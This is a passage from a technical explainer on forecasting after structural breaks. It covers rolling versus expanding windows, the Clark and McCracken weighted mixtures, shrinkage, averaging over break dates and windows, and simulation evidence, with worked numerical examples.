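The added error $A(\alpha)$ is a parabola in $\alpha$, so it rises equally fast on both sides of its minimum, $\alpha^*$. Using all the data means $\alpha=1$, and using only post-break data means $\alpha=0$. Whichever value is closer to $\alpha^*$ gives the better forecast, so post-break data alone beat the full sample exactly when $\alpha^*$ is below one half. This happens when $n\,b(1-b)\,q$ exceeds 1. For a mean, this is the earlier condition that the shift exceeds one standard error of its estimate.

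The two shifts in the example are 2 and 0.8 standard errors. Squaring these numbers gives $n\,b(1-b)\,q$, so the weights are $1/(1+2^2)=0.20$ and $1/(1+0.8^2)=0.61$. A forecaster can so compute the weight from an ordinary t-statistic, if the estimate of the shift is reasonably accurate.

By the same symmetry, a plain 50:50 average beats both the full sample and the post-break data when $\alpha^*$ lies between one quarter and three quarters, which means a shift of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 standard errors. For the shift of 0.2, equal weights are almost as good as the best weights, with an added error of 0.0264 compared with 0.0256. For the shift of 0.5, their added error is 0.060, which is worse than using only post-break data.

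### How the weight changes as data accumulate

The best single window ignored a shift of 0.2 for the first 14 periods and then shortened quickly. The mixture adjusts more gradually. With 80 observations from before the break, the two develop like this:

| Observations since the break | Old share of the best single window | Weight on the expanding forecast | Total weight on old data in the mixture |
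|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 0.74 | 66% |
| 20 | 62% | 0.61 | 49% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.45 | 28% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.36 | 16% |

Ten periods after the break, the best single window is the whole sample, with an added error of 0.043. The mixture lowers this to 0.034. Later, the mixture gives old data slightly more weight than the best window does, because it can spread the weight over all 80 observations.

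Clark and McCracken write that all the weight eventually moves to the rolling forecast. Their formula does not quite imply this when the number of pre-break observations is fixed. In this example, the weight on the expanding forecast falls towards 0.24, not zero. This matters little, because by then the expanding window consists almost entirely of post-break data, so the total weight on pre-break observations still goes to zero.

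### Estimating the weight

To use the formula, a forecaster must estimate the break date, the change in the coefficients and the noise terms. Even in a favourable case, this removes much of the gain. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the forecaster knows its variance and the break date, but estimates the shift by subtracting the old average from the new one. The mixture's added error, averaged across the possible estimates, is then about 0.057 for a true shift of 0.5 and 0.037 for a true shift of 0.2.

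Both figures are slightly worse than the better simple forecast, which uses only post-break data in the first case (0.050) and all the data in the second (0.036). But the forecaster does not know which case applies. Using all the data would give 0.170 after the larger shift, and using only post-break data would give 0.050 after the smaller one. The estimated mixture stays fairly close to the better choice in both cases, so its main practical use is to protect against a bad choice of window.

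One response is to use a fixed weight instead of estimating one. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) describes a demand-forecasting system that uses the full sample until a test detects a break, then averages full-sample and post-break forecasts equally. The paper justifies equal weights by their simplicity and past performance, and notes that estimated optimal weights often do poorly in applications. In the example, equal weights do about as well as estimated ones after the shift of 0.5 and clearly better after the shift of 0.2. After a shift of 1, however, they would add 0.180 to the squared error, compared with 0.050 for post-break data alone.

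Others have kept looking for a better data-based weight. In *Optimal forecast under structural breaks*, Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022) developed an estimator that combines full-sample and post-break estimates.

### Shrinking rolling estimates towards expanding ones

Clark and McCracken also proposed a combination that does not require an estimate of the break's size. It uses Bayesian shrinkage. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts from a prior, meaning an initial estimate with a stated uncertainty, and updates it with data. Here the forecaster

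1. estimates the coefficients on all the data, which gives $\hat\beta_E$;
2. treats $\hat\beta_E$ as the prior estimate, and its ordinary standard errors as the uncertainty of the prior;
3. updates this prior with the data in the rolling window, whose own estimate is $\hat\beta_L$.

Write $S_E$ for the sum of $x_s x_s'$ over all usable observations and $S_L$ for the same sum over the rolling window. The result is

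$$\hat\beta_W=(S_E+S_L)^{-1}S_E\,\hat\beta_E+(S_E+S_L)^{-1}S_L\,\hat\beta_L.$$

This is the same as running least squares on all the data and counting the observations in the rolling window twice. The noise variance cancels out, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate it. A strict Bayesian would object that the prior already contains the data used to update it. Clark and McCracken acknowledge that they use data to set the prior, and suggest calling the prior "objective" rather than subjective.

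For a mean, the weights are simply $n/(n+R)$ on the expanding average and $R/(n+R)$ on the rolling one. With 100 observations and a window of 20, they are 0.83 and 0.17 whatever the size of the break. The added errors, again with 20 post-break observations, show how cautious this is:

| Forecast | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.170 |
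| Latest 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Shrinkage, window of 20 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.122 |

If the mean never shifted, shrinkage barely reduces accuracy. It captures most of the possible gain after a small shift but leaves a large bias after a bigger one. The rolling forecast never gets more than half the weight, because its window is never longer than the full sample. The method therefore still uses old data even when they have become useless.

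In a regression, the weights are matrices because the window may be more informative about some coefficients than about others. In a model with one predictor and no constant, a window of the latest 20 observations contains half the sample's information if the predictor's squared values average four times as much there as in the earlier 80. The weight on the rolling estimate then rises from one sixth to one third. With several correlated predictors, evidence about one coefficient also affects the estimates of the others, and a single weight cannot capture this.

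The forecaster still has to choose the window. Clark and McCracken use all post-break observations, following Corollary 3.2, and also try fixed-length windows, which don't require break tests.

### Averaging over possible break dates

Bayesian model averaging addresses uncertainty about the break date by considering a range of dates and weighting each by how well it fits the data. Clark and McCracken adapted the method from earlier work on forecasting US inflation.

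At each forecast origin $t$, the forecaster sets up one model without a break and one for each possible break date from observation 20 to observation $t-20$. At origin 100, there are 61 models with a break. Each lets all coefficients change at its break date, so its forecast matches that of a rolling window starting just after that date. Averaging the forecasts from all the models therefore combines the expanding forecast with rolling forecasts for every window length from 20 to 80.

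The weight on a model is proportional to its prior probability times

$$(1+\phi)^{-p/2}\,S^{-(t+1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients, including those for the break. $S^2$ is the model's sum of squared residuals plus a penalty for moving away from the expanding-window estimates. The constant $\phi$ controls that penalty, with a smaller $\phi$ pulling the models more strongly towards the expanding window. Clark and McCracken report results for $\phi=0.2$, the value that seemed to work best among those they tried.

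With this value, only one sixth of a break model's improvement in fit counts. Suppose that at origin 100 a break at some date would lower the sum of squared residuals by 12%. $S^2$ then falls by 2%, which multiplies the second factor by about 2.8. If the break also raises the number of coefficients from three to six, the first factor lowers the weight by about a quarter. Together, the two factors make this model about twice as probable as the one without a break, before taking the priors into account.

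The priors matter a great deal. Giving all 62 models the same prior probability gives only 1.6% to the model without a break, and so assumes that a break is 98% likely. Clark and McCracken therefore also tried a prior of 0.7 on the expanding forecast, with the remaining 0.3 divided among the break models. In their simulations, the equal prior gave better forecasts after breaks, while the 0.7 prior gave better forecasts on stable data.

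### The published article

All these formulas come from the 2004 working paper. In its abstract, Clark and McCracken mention Bayesian shrinkage and model averaging, and say that the expanding window is often difficult to beat. They published the final article in the *International Economic Review* in 2009. They leave all of this out of its abstract and say more simply that combining forecasts can often improve on both the expanding window and a rolling window of fixed length. The 2008 version, issued through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has nearly the same abstract as the article. The article may still cover methods that its abstract omits, so the new wording shows at most a change of emphasis towards the simple weighted average.

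### More than one break, and breaks with unknown dates

The optimal mixture applies to linear models, squared errors and a single break. It is exact for a mean in a sample of any size, but for a regression it is a large-sample result that assumes a local break. Squared error treats predicting too high and predicting too low alike, so a forecaster for whom predicting too high is worse would want a different weight.

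When there is a second break, the best weights can be largest on the oldest data. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations and breaks after observations 30 and 60. In terms of a mean, the series starts half a standard deviation of the noise below its current level, then stays one and a half standard deviations above it for 30 observations. The best weights are 0.0136 on each of the oldest observations, 0.0046 on each of the middle ones and 0.0113 on each of the current ones. The oldest data get the most weight because their downward bias offsets the upward bias of the middle data. A mixture of an expanding window and the data since the last break can't reproduce these weights, since it gives all earlier observations the same weight. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, allow for several breaks by keeping all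 the data and giving each interval between breaks its own weight.

Even with a single break, an error in its date can undo the benefit. Suppose the mean shifted by 0.5 and the break was twenty observations ago. If the forecaster knows the size of the shift but dates it ten periods too early or too late, the added error rises from 0.042 to about 0.068, which is worse than using only the twenty observations since the break. Pesaran and colleagues show that in large samples, uncertainty about the date affects the best weights more than uncertainty about the size does, because the first effect shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the second in proportion to $1/n^2$.

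Recent breaks are especially hard to date, because standard tests need a stretch of observations after the break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tried a version of the mixture for this situation. Their forecaster tests for a break every period, using critical values that allow for the repeated testing, and uses the full sample until a test detects one. The forecaster then treats the detection date as the break date and waits for enough new data to estimate a second model. Weight shifts to the second model in equal steps until the forecast relies on it entirely. This brought only small improvements in simulations and on many UK and US economic series, and Eklund and colleagues preferred methods that do not depend on detecting a break.

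## Choosing a window when change is gradual or its date unknown

Clark and McCracken's formulas assume that the coefficients jump once and then stay constant, and a forecaster who uses the formulas has to estimate when the jump happened. Many changes are too gradual to have such a date. If households take decades to switch from cash to cards, for example, the link between cash holdings and spending shifts a little every year.

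### A mean that drifts steadily

Suppose the mean of a series rises by $g$ every period, and each observation equals the current mean plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster averages the latest $R$ observations. On average these are $(R+1)/2$ periods older than the one being forecast, so the forecast is too low by $g(R+1)/2$, or roughly $gR/2$. On top of the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, the window therefore adds about

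$$A(R)=\frac{g^2R^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

to the MSFE. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$R^*=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{g^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, the best window is 17 observations for a drift of 0.02 per period and 27 for a drift of 0.01. Halving the drift lengthens the best window by only about 60%. The table gives the added error for several windows, using the exact lag of $(R+1)/2$.

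| Window | No drift | Drift of 0.01 | Drift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.091 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.265 | 1.030 |

A window 25% longer or shorter than the best length raises the added error by less than 10%. With larger mistakes, too long a window is worse than too short a one. Doubling the best length raises the added error by two thirds, while halving it raises the added error by about 40%. After the single shift of 0.2, by contrast, too short a window was worse than too long a one.

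The formula for $R^*$ does not include a break date or the sample size, so the same window length remains best at every forecast origin as long as the drift stays constant. A rolling window of fixed length therefore suits this case. After a single break, the best length changes as the forecast origin moves, and a fixed window cannot match it.

Large-sample theory again needs the change per period to shrink as the sample grows. Let the mean move by $c$ in total over a sample of $T$ observations, so that $g=c/T$. Then

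$$R^*=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

For $c=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the best window is 27 observations out of 100, 126 out of 1,000 and 585 out of 10,000. The window gets longer, but its share of the sample falls from 27% to 6%. The squared bias is proportional to $R^2/T^2$, so it shrinks only if $R$ grows more slowly than $T$. The variance is proportional to $1/R$, so it shrinks only if $R$ grows. The best window grows like $T^{2/3}$ because both errors then fall at the same rate.

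Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, prove that the same rate holds for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. They point out that a forecaster can't choose a window from the rate alone, because the constant in front of $T^{2/3}$ depends on how fast the coefficients change.

Some forecasters choose a window using knowledge from outside the data. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, describe a May 2023 parliamentary hearing at which a committee chair asked why the Bank of England, which is over 300 years old, considers only the last 30 years when assessing risks to inflation. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, answered that the Bank had targeted inflation for those 30 years and had followed a different policy before. But the 30 years up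 to 2019 had no shocks on the scale of COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine, so a window chosen to match the policy left out large shocks.

### Estimating the best window

Inoue, Jin and Rossi's method replaces the unknown current coefficients with an estimate, and then looks for the rolling window whose forecast comes closest to the one that this estimate implies. In the version they tested, the forecaster

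1. tests whether the coefficients are constant, and uses the full sample if the test does not reject this at the 5% level;
2. otherwise picks a "pilot" window by cross-validation, which means comparing how well different windows would have forecast recent observations;
3. fits a straight-line path to each coefficient over the pilot window, and takes the value at the end of the line, $\tilde\beta$, as the estimate for today;
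4. computes the ordinary rolling estimate $\hat\beta_R$ for each candidate $R$, and chooses the $R$ that minimises $\left(\hat\beta_R'x_T-\tilde\beta'x_T\right)^2$.

The third step is a local linear regression of the outcome on the predictors and on the predictors multiplied by $(t-T)/T$. Unlike a rolling average, the estimate at the end of the fitted line does not lag behind a trend, but it is noisier. For a mean estimated over a pilot window of $R_0$ observations, its variance is about $4\sigma^2/R_0$, four times that of a plain average over the same window.

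This noise can easily lead to choosing the wrong window. With 100 observations in the pilot window and $\sigma=1$, the standard error of the pilot estimate is 0.2, which is about how far a 40-observation average lags behind a mean that drifts by 0.01 per period. In theory the problem disappears in large samples if the pilot window is much longer than all the candidates. With 100 observations, Inoue and colleagues search between 32 and at least 86, so the pilot window cannot be much longer than the longest candidates. Their lower limit, the larger of $1.5\,T^{2/3}$ and 20, also excludes the best windows in the example above, 17 and 27.

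A forecaster could also forecast from the fitted line itself. If the drift is steady, a line through all 100 observations adds only about 0.04 to the squared error, less than the 0.057 of the best rolling window. With a pilot window of 50, the line adds about 0.08, and the rolling window does better. In simulations, Inoue and colleagues found that local linear forecasts did well one period ahead but tended to do poorly two periods ahead, and were sensitive to how the coefficients moved.

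Those simulations covered 22 processes, with 5,000 series for each and samples of 100 and 200 observations. Some processes had constant coefficients, some had a single break, and others had coefficients that followed a line, a curve or a random walk. When the coefficients moved smoothly, the selected window gave considerably better forecasts than the full sample. It was also competitive with methods designed for sudden breaks, even when the break came in the last 5% of the sample. With constant coefficients it did slightly worse than the full sample, because the test in the first step wrongly detects instability 5% of the time. Noise in the pilot estimate also reduced accuracy, since a version that used the true current coefficients almost always performed best.

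Inoue and colleagues then forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, and compared their method with a 40-quarter rolling window. For output growth, their method often did better, cutting the RMSFE by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation, it rarely beat the 40-quarter window at short horizons. They suggest this is because the inflation equations were stable, as their tests for constant coefficients indicated. But if the coefficients were stable, the method would usually select the full sample, which should forecast better than 40 quarters. Stability alone therefore does not explain the result, and the tests may have missed some real changes. The method also did less well during the 2007–09 recession, possibly because of a single extreme observation.

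The theory allows for lagged outcomes as predictors and for forecasts several periods ahead, which earlier methods for selecting a window did not. It does not cover series with a unit root, in which shocks have permanent effects. The method also uses the same window for all coefficients. If one coefficient drifts and another is constant, no single length suits both, and Inoue and colleagues expect the method to perform worse in models with many predictors.

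### Models with estimated common factors

Forecasters with hundreds of predictors often summarise them in a few common factors, indexes that capture how the series move together. They usually estimate the factors by principal components, which finds the combinations of series that account for most of their joint variation. The choice of window then affects both the estimated factors and their estimated relationship to the outcome, because the forecaster uses the same $R$ observations for both.

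Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method of Inoue, Jin and Rossi to this case. Both the forecasting coefficients and each series' sensitivity to the factors may change smoothly. The forecast error has three parts: future noise, error in the coefficients, and error in the estimated factors. The second is of order $1/\sqrt R+R/T$, as before. With $N$ series, the third is of order

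$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt R\,\delta},\qquad \delta^2=\min\left(N,\,R,\,\frac{T^2}{R^2}\right).$$

The first term depends only on the number of series, so using four times as many series halves it. The second term grows when the window is very long, because $T^2/R^2$ is then small. When $T^2/R^2$ is the smallest of the three quantities, the second term equals $\sqrt R/T$. This is smaller than the $R/T$ from drifting coefficients, so in large samples coefficient drift remains the main reason to avoid a long window.

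Principal components identify the factors only up to a "rotation", meaning that different mixtures of the same factors fit the data equally well. Two windows may produce different mixtures, so a forecaster cannot compare their coefficients directly. The forecasts are still comparable, because the coefficients change to offset any change in the mixture. Djogbenou therefore chooses the $R$ whose forecast is closest to one made with local linear regressions, which estimate the current factors and coefficients over a long pilot window.

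In Djogbenou's simulations, the method substantially reduced the MSFE. The paper does not apply it to real data. The paper also assumes that the number of factors stays the same, although a large break can change how many factors the standard criteria find.

### Keeping the longest window that recent data do not reject

Banks and regulators forecast risk measures as well as averages. One is Value-at-Risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. Analysts commonly estimate both from the latest 250 or 500 trading days. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* proposes a way to choose the window each day without a pilot estimate or a model of how the data change.

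The forecaster uses the longest window that does not do significantly worse than any shorter one. To check a 500-day window against a 100-day one, the forecaster estimates the risk measure from each and scores both estimates on the latest 100 days. The 100-day estimate always scores at least as well, because it is the best fit to those days. The forecaster therefore rejects the 500-day window if its estimate scores worse by more than chance would explain.

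The forecaster sets the threshold with a bootstrap. This means repeatedly drawing 100 days at random, with replacement, from the latest 100, re-estimating the risk measure each time, and recording how much worse the new estimate scores on the original 100 days. The suggested threshold is the 90th percentile of these differences. If observations close in time are related, the forecaster draws blocks of consecutive days instead of single days. To limit computation, the candidate window lengths are 5 days apart below 50 days and further apart above that.

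In simulations with sudden breaks, smooth changes and shifting volatility, the method generally had lower forecast losses than fixed or full-sample windows. When volatility shifted, it had the lowest MSFE of the methods compared. On financial data, its forecasts adjusted quickly to the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, while those from fixed and full-sample windows adjusted after long delays.

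However, the rule discards older data only when the evidence against keeping it is strong. For a drifting mean and squared errors, the gap between the scores of windows $k$ and $i$ is about $g^2(k-i)^2/4$ if both averages equal their expected values, and the threshold is about $2.7\sigma^2/i$. With $\sigma=1$ and a drift of 0.02, a window of 56 observations would pass every comparison, although the best length is 17. In practice, noise would cause some windows to fail earlier. Still, a window can be too long for accurate forecasting well before a test at a conventional significance level detects the problem.

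### Averaging over many windows

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single window by making a forecast from each of many windows and averaging them. Pesaran and Pick studied averages that weight the forecasts equally, which requires no estimate of a break. With 100 observations and every window from 10 to 100, the newest ten observations are in all 91 windows and each get a weight of 2.6%, while the oldest is in one window and gets 0.01%.

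The next table compares this average with other forecasts when $\sigma=1$. The shifts happened 20 observations ago, and the drifts last the whole sample. The last two rows use exponential weights, explained below.

| Forecast | No change | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Drift of 0.01 | Drift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.265 | 1.030 |
| Best single window | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
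| Average over windows 10–100 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.095 | 0.330 |
| Exponential, $\gamma=0.95$ | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.177 |
| Exponential, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.725 |

After the shift of 0.2, the average does better than the best single window and nearly as well as the best mixture of full-sample and post-break forecasts, which adds 0.026 to the error. If nothing has changed, averaging adds only 0.007 to the error of the full-sample forecast. Averaging does much worse under steady drift, because the long windows pull the forecast towards old data.

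Pesaran and Pick prove that after a single shift in the mean, the average always has less bias than the longest window in it. Its variance is usually higher, so it can be less accurate when the shift is very small. In this example, the average is more accurate than the full sample once the shift exceeds about 0.14.

Pesaran and Pick simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations to compare averaging with the common practice of estimating the break date and using only later data. For a shift of 0.4 that happened 20 observations ago, averaging lowered the MSFE by 0.164. The post-break forecast had a lower MSFE only when the shift was as large as the standard deviation of the noise. The difference was 0.014 when that larger shift was 20 observations old and 0.242 when it was 10 observations old.

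Averaging can also fail when the noise changes. Pesaran and Pick give an example in which the mean shifted by 0.2, measured against the new noise, at the same time as the standard deviation of the noise fell to a tenth of its old value. Ten observations after the change, averaging over windows of 10 or more did worse than the full sample, because most of the windows still contained many noisy observations. Averaging did much better twenty observations after the change.

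They also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 share indexes, with data up to November 2008. Averaging forecasts over windows of up to three years gave an RMSFE 3.2% lower than that of post-break forecasts, and was significantly more accurate for 8 of the 20 series. But an expanding window gave an RMSFE 3.0% lower, and a single rolling window of 85 weeks, the average length of the windows used in averaging, gave one 3.2% lower. Averaging was not significantly more accurate than the expanding window for any series. Most of the improvement over post-break forecasts therefore came from not relying on estimated break dates.

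### Giving old observations less weight

Exponential down-weighting is an older way to favour recent data. An observation $j$ periods old gets a weight proportional to $\gamma^j$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. The weight halves about every 14 periods if $\gamma=0.95$ and about every 69 if $\gamma=0.99$.

The forecaster still faces the trade-off between bias and noise, but now chooses $\gamma$ instead of $R$. For steady drift in a long sample, the best value is about $1-(4g^2/\sigma^2)^{1/3}$, which is 0.88 for a drift of 0.02 and 0.93 for a drift of 0.01. To the same approximation as the formula for $R^*$, the best exponential weights add as much error as the best rolling window, so fading out old observations has no advantage here over dropping them all at once.

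The last two rows of the table show that a poor choice of $\gamma$ can make the forecast much less accurate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the forecast is almost as good as the full-sample forecast when nothing changes, but it has a large bias under drift. With $\gamma=0.95$, it is more accurate under drift but noisier when the mean is stable. This noise adds at least 0.026 however long the sample is, because the weight on old observations becomes negligible. Pesaran and Pick found that the choice of $\gamma$ affected the comparison with averaging more than the date of the break or the length of the shortest window in the average did.

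Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich derived observation weights from the type of change instead of assuming a shape for them. They worked out two-value weights for a single break and other weights for continuous change. If the break date is unknown, they average the best weights over the possible dates. When the break is large, the best weights are close to zero before it and equal after it, which amounts to using a post-break window. Averaging these weights therefore gives nearly the same forecast as averaging over windows if all dates are equally likely.

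Boot and Pick report that, in their application, allowing for uncertainty about the date of the change made forecasts substantially more accurate than using weights based on a single estimated date. The derivation assumes independent noise and predictors unrelated to that noise, so it does not cover models with lagged outcomes.

### Testing whether a break is large enough to matter

The remaining approach is to react only to breaks large enough that post-break data give more accurate forecasts than the full sample. Boot and Pick designed their test for this, starting from the result that the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate when the break is one standard error in size.

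If the break date is known, the forecaster estimates how much the break changes the current forecast, divides the estimate by its standard error and squares the result. A test for any change at the 5% level rejects when this number exceeds 3.84, which means an estimated change of more than 1.96 standard errors. To conclude at the same level that the true change is larger than one standard error, the forecaster needs a number above 7.00, or an estimated change of more than 2.65 standard errors.

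If the break date is unknown, the break has to be larger still, because errors in the date make the post-break forecast worse. How much larger depends on when the break happened. The table gives the break size, in standard errors, at which each forecast becomes as accurate as the full-sample forecast.

| Position of the break in the sample | Post-break forecast | Mixture with estimated weight | 5% critical value, post-break test |
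|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.99 | 2.81 | 23.7 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 1.75 | 16.7 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 1.03 | 11.4 |

Donald Andrews's standard test for a break at an unknown date has a critical value of 8.85 wherever the break is. Boot and Pick's critical values are higher for early breaks because forecasters tend to date these breaks too late. They then discard useful post-break data without any benefit. Forecasters tend to date late breaks too early, which leaves some pre-break data in the window and can make the forecast less noisy.

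Boot and Pick compared the two tests on 130 monthly series from the FRED-MD database. They made forecasts one month ahead from 1970 to 2015, and at each forecast origin they tested for a shift in the intercept within the latest 120 months. In models with one lag of the series, the standard test found a break in 21.9% of the windows, and Boot and Pick's test found one that mattered for forecasting in 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Some labour-market and consumption series had relevant breaks in up to 70% of the windows, while price and stock-market series had hardly any.

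In windows where at least one test found a break, using Boot and Pick's test instead of the standard test to choose between the post-break data and all 120 months reduced MSFE by an average of 5.2% with one lag and 7.1% with six. These figures measure the benefit of ignoring breaks that are too small to matter, but they do not show that reacting to the remaining breaks beats always using all 120 months. The test assumes a single break in each window, so Boot and Pick kept the windows short to make several breaks less likely.

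A forecaster can begin Inoue, Jin and Rossi's procedure with this same test. Boot and Pick found that doing so gave more accurate forecasts on these series than beginning with the standard test.

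## What simulations show

Algebra can give the best window after a break of known size and date. It is much less helpful when the forecaster has to find the break first, because the estimated date depends on the data in complicated ways. Economists study that case with simulations, also called Monte Carlo experiments. The researcher chooses the process that generates the data, including any break, and a computer draws the noise many times to create artificial series. The researcher then applies every forecasting method to each series and averages each method's errors. Because the researcher knows the true break date, they can also compare forecasts that use it with forecasts that use an estimated date.

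### Clark and McCracken's experiment

For their 2004 paper, Clark and McCracken generated 1,000 samples of 200 observations for each case. The outcome $y$ depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of a predictor $x$:

$$y_t=b_y\,y_{t-1}+b_x\,x_{t-1}+u_t,\qquad x_t=0.5\,x_{t-1}+v_t,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. At the start $b_x$ is 0.5, and $b_y$ is 0.3 in one version and 0.9 in a more persistent one. In the stable cases these values never change. The larger break lowers $b_y$ by 0.3 and sets $b_x$ to zero, which turns the less persistent series into pure noise. The smaller break only sets $b_x$ to zero.

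The break comes at observation 60 or 80, and no second break follows. The first forecast is for observation 101, so the forecaster starts with at least 20 observations from after the break. The forecasting model has the right predictors and a constant, so the forecaster estimates three coefficients.

The table shows results for the less persistent series over 40 one-step forecasts. Each figure is a method's average MSFE divided by the expanding window's.

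| Forecast | Stable | Larger break at 80 | Larger break at 60 | Smaller break at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 20 observations | 1.159 | 0.945 | 1.011 | 1.012 |
| Rolling, 40 observations | 1.056 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Rolling 40 with shrinkage | 1.003 | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.014 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Best mixture, break known | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.911 |
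| Best mixture, break estimated | 1.011 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.977 |
| Model averaging, equal priors | 1.024 | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Model averaging, prior of 0.7 on the expanding window | 1.002 | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.952 |

### When nothing changes

In all the stable cases, a 20-observation rolling window raised the MSFE by 15% to 22% relative to the expanding window, and a 40-observation window raised it by 5% to 8%. The large-sample formula for the loss from discarding data gives about 12% and just under 5%. The formula is approximate and understates the loss when three coefficients are estimated from 20 observations. The losses were largest in the more persistent series.

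Shrinking the rolling estimates towards the expanding ones removed nearly all of this loss. The remaining loss was at most 0.3% with a fixed window of 20 or 40, and at most 0.5% with a window starting at an estimated break. Model averaging with equal priors led to a loss of 2% to 3%.

Testing for a break before shortening the window also makes forecasts less accurate on stable data. Clark and McCracken ran a 5% test at every forecast origin, without adjusting for repeated testing. In the less persistent series, the test found at least one nonexistent break in 14% of samples with 20 forecasts and 32% of samples with 100. The average loss of accuracy was only 1% to 1.5%, because the forecaster still used all the data at most origins. A stricter test would find fewer nonexistent breaks but miss more real ones.

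### The timing of the break

After the larger break at observation 80, the 40-observation rolling window had a ratio of 0.889 and the 20-observation window had a ratio of 0.945, so both were more accurate than the expanding window. When the break came 20 observations earlier, the 20-observation window's ratio rose to 1.011, making it less accurate than the expanding window.

The shorter window's MSFE was about 1.19 in both break cases and in the stable case, because a window of 20 contains only post-break data from the first forecast onwards. These figures come from multiplying each ratio by the expanding window's MSFE. The ratios differ because the expanding window's MSFE was 1.25 with the break at 80, 1.17 with the break at 60 and 1.03 with no break. An earlier break leaves the expanding window with more new data and a smaller share of old data, so dropping the old data helps less.

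The window of 40 is more sensitive to a late break, since half of its observations at the first forecast origin predate a break at observation 80. Its MSFE was 1.11 with that break and 1.09 with the break at 60. It still beat the window of 20 in both cases because its lower noise outweighed the bias from some old observations.

The ratio also depends on how many forecasts the researcher scores. With the break at 80, the 20-observation window had a ratio of 0.922 over the first 20 forecasts and 1.002 over 100. A researcher who stopped after 20 forecasts would therefore recommend a short window that has no benefit over 100.

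### The cost of finding the break

For a forecaster who knew the larger break at observation 80, the best mixture of expanding and post-break forecasts cut the MSFE by 14.0%. Having to estimate the break roughly halved this gain, to 7.2%. For the smaller break, the gain fell from 8.9% to 2.3%. In the more persistent series, with a smaller break at the same date, it fell from 8.3% to 0.8%.

Most of this loss comes from detecting and dating the break. Clark and McCracken also tried forecasts that used the true break date but estimated the size of the break. They report, without giving figures, that these forecasts did essentially as well as those using the true date and size. This fits the earlier calculation for a mean, where estimating a shift of 0.5 with a known date raised the total MSFE by only about 1.4%.

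The test often reacted late or not at all. With the larger break at observation 80, it detected no break at any of the first 20 origins in 25% of samples, and none at any of the first 40 in 11%. The forecaster keeps using all the data until the test rejects stability. The test also requires at least 20 observations on each side of a break, so at the first origin a break at observation 80 is at the edge of the range it can search.

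A wrong break date harms shrinkage much less. Its ratio was 0.944 when the window started at the true break and 0.943 when it started at the most likely estimated date, whether or not the test found the break significant. Requiring significance at the 5% level raised the ratio to 0.958. Shrinkage never gives the post-break estimates much weight, so reacting to a false break does little harm, and requiring significance loses more accuracy than it gains.

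Model averaging avoids picking a break date. With equal priors it cut the MSFE by 12.2%, most of the reduction that a forecaster who knew the break could achieve. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Clark and McCracken chose the shrinkage setting after trying several, and because each break model in the average contains exactly one break, as the artificial data do. Exponential weights with $\gamma=0.99$ don't require a break date either, and had a ratio of 0.918, slightly better than the mixture with an estimated break.

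### Small gains that come often

After the larger break at observation 80, shrinkage with a 40-observation window cut the average MSFE by 4.7%, while the plain rolling window cut it by 11.1%. Yet shrinkage beat the expanding window in 95.7% of samples, compared with 83.6% for the rolling window. Clark and McCracken explain that shrinkage makes the results vary much less from sample to sample.

A little algebra shows why. Let $e$ be the expanding window's forecast error, and let $g$ be the rolling forecast minus the expanding forecast. A forecast that moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the expanding to the rolling forecast has the error $e-wg$. Its squared error is lower than the expanding window's by

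$$2w\,eg-w^2g^2.$$

Averaged over a sample, this is positive when the mean of $eg$ exceeds $w/2$ times the mean of $g^2$. For the rolling window $w$ is 1, so the threshold is one half. Shrinkage with a window of 40 moves roughly a quarter of the way here, which lowers the threshold to one eighth. (In a regression the weights are matrices, so a single $w$ is only an approximation.)

In some samples, the rolling forecast moves in the right direction but too far, so shrinkage beats the expanding window but the rolling window loses to it. This also happens on stable data, where shrinkage beat the expanding window in 38% of samples and the rolling window did so in 18%, although both lost on average.

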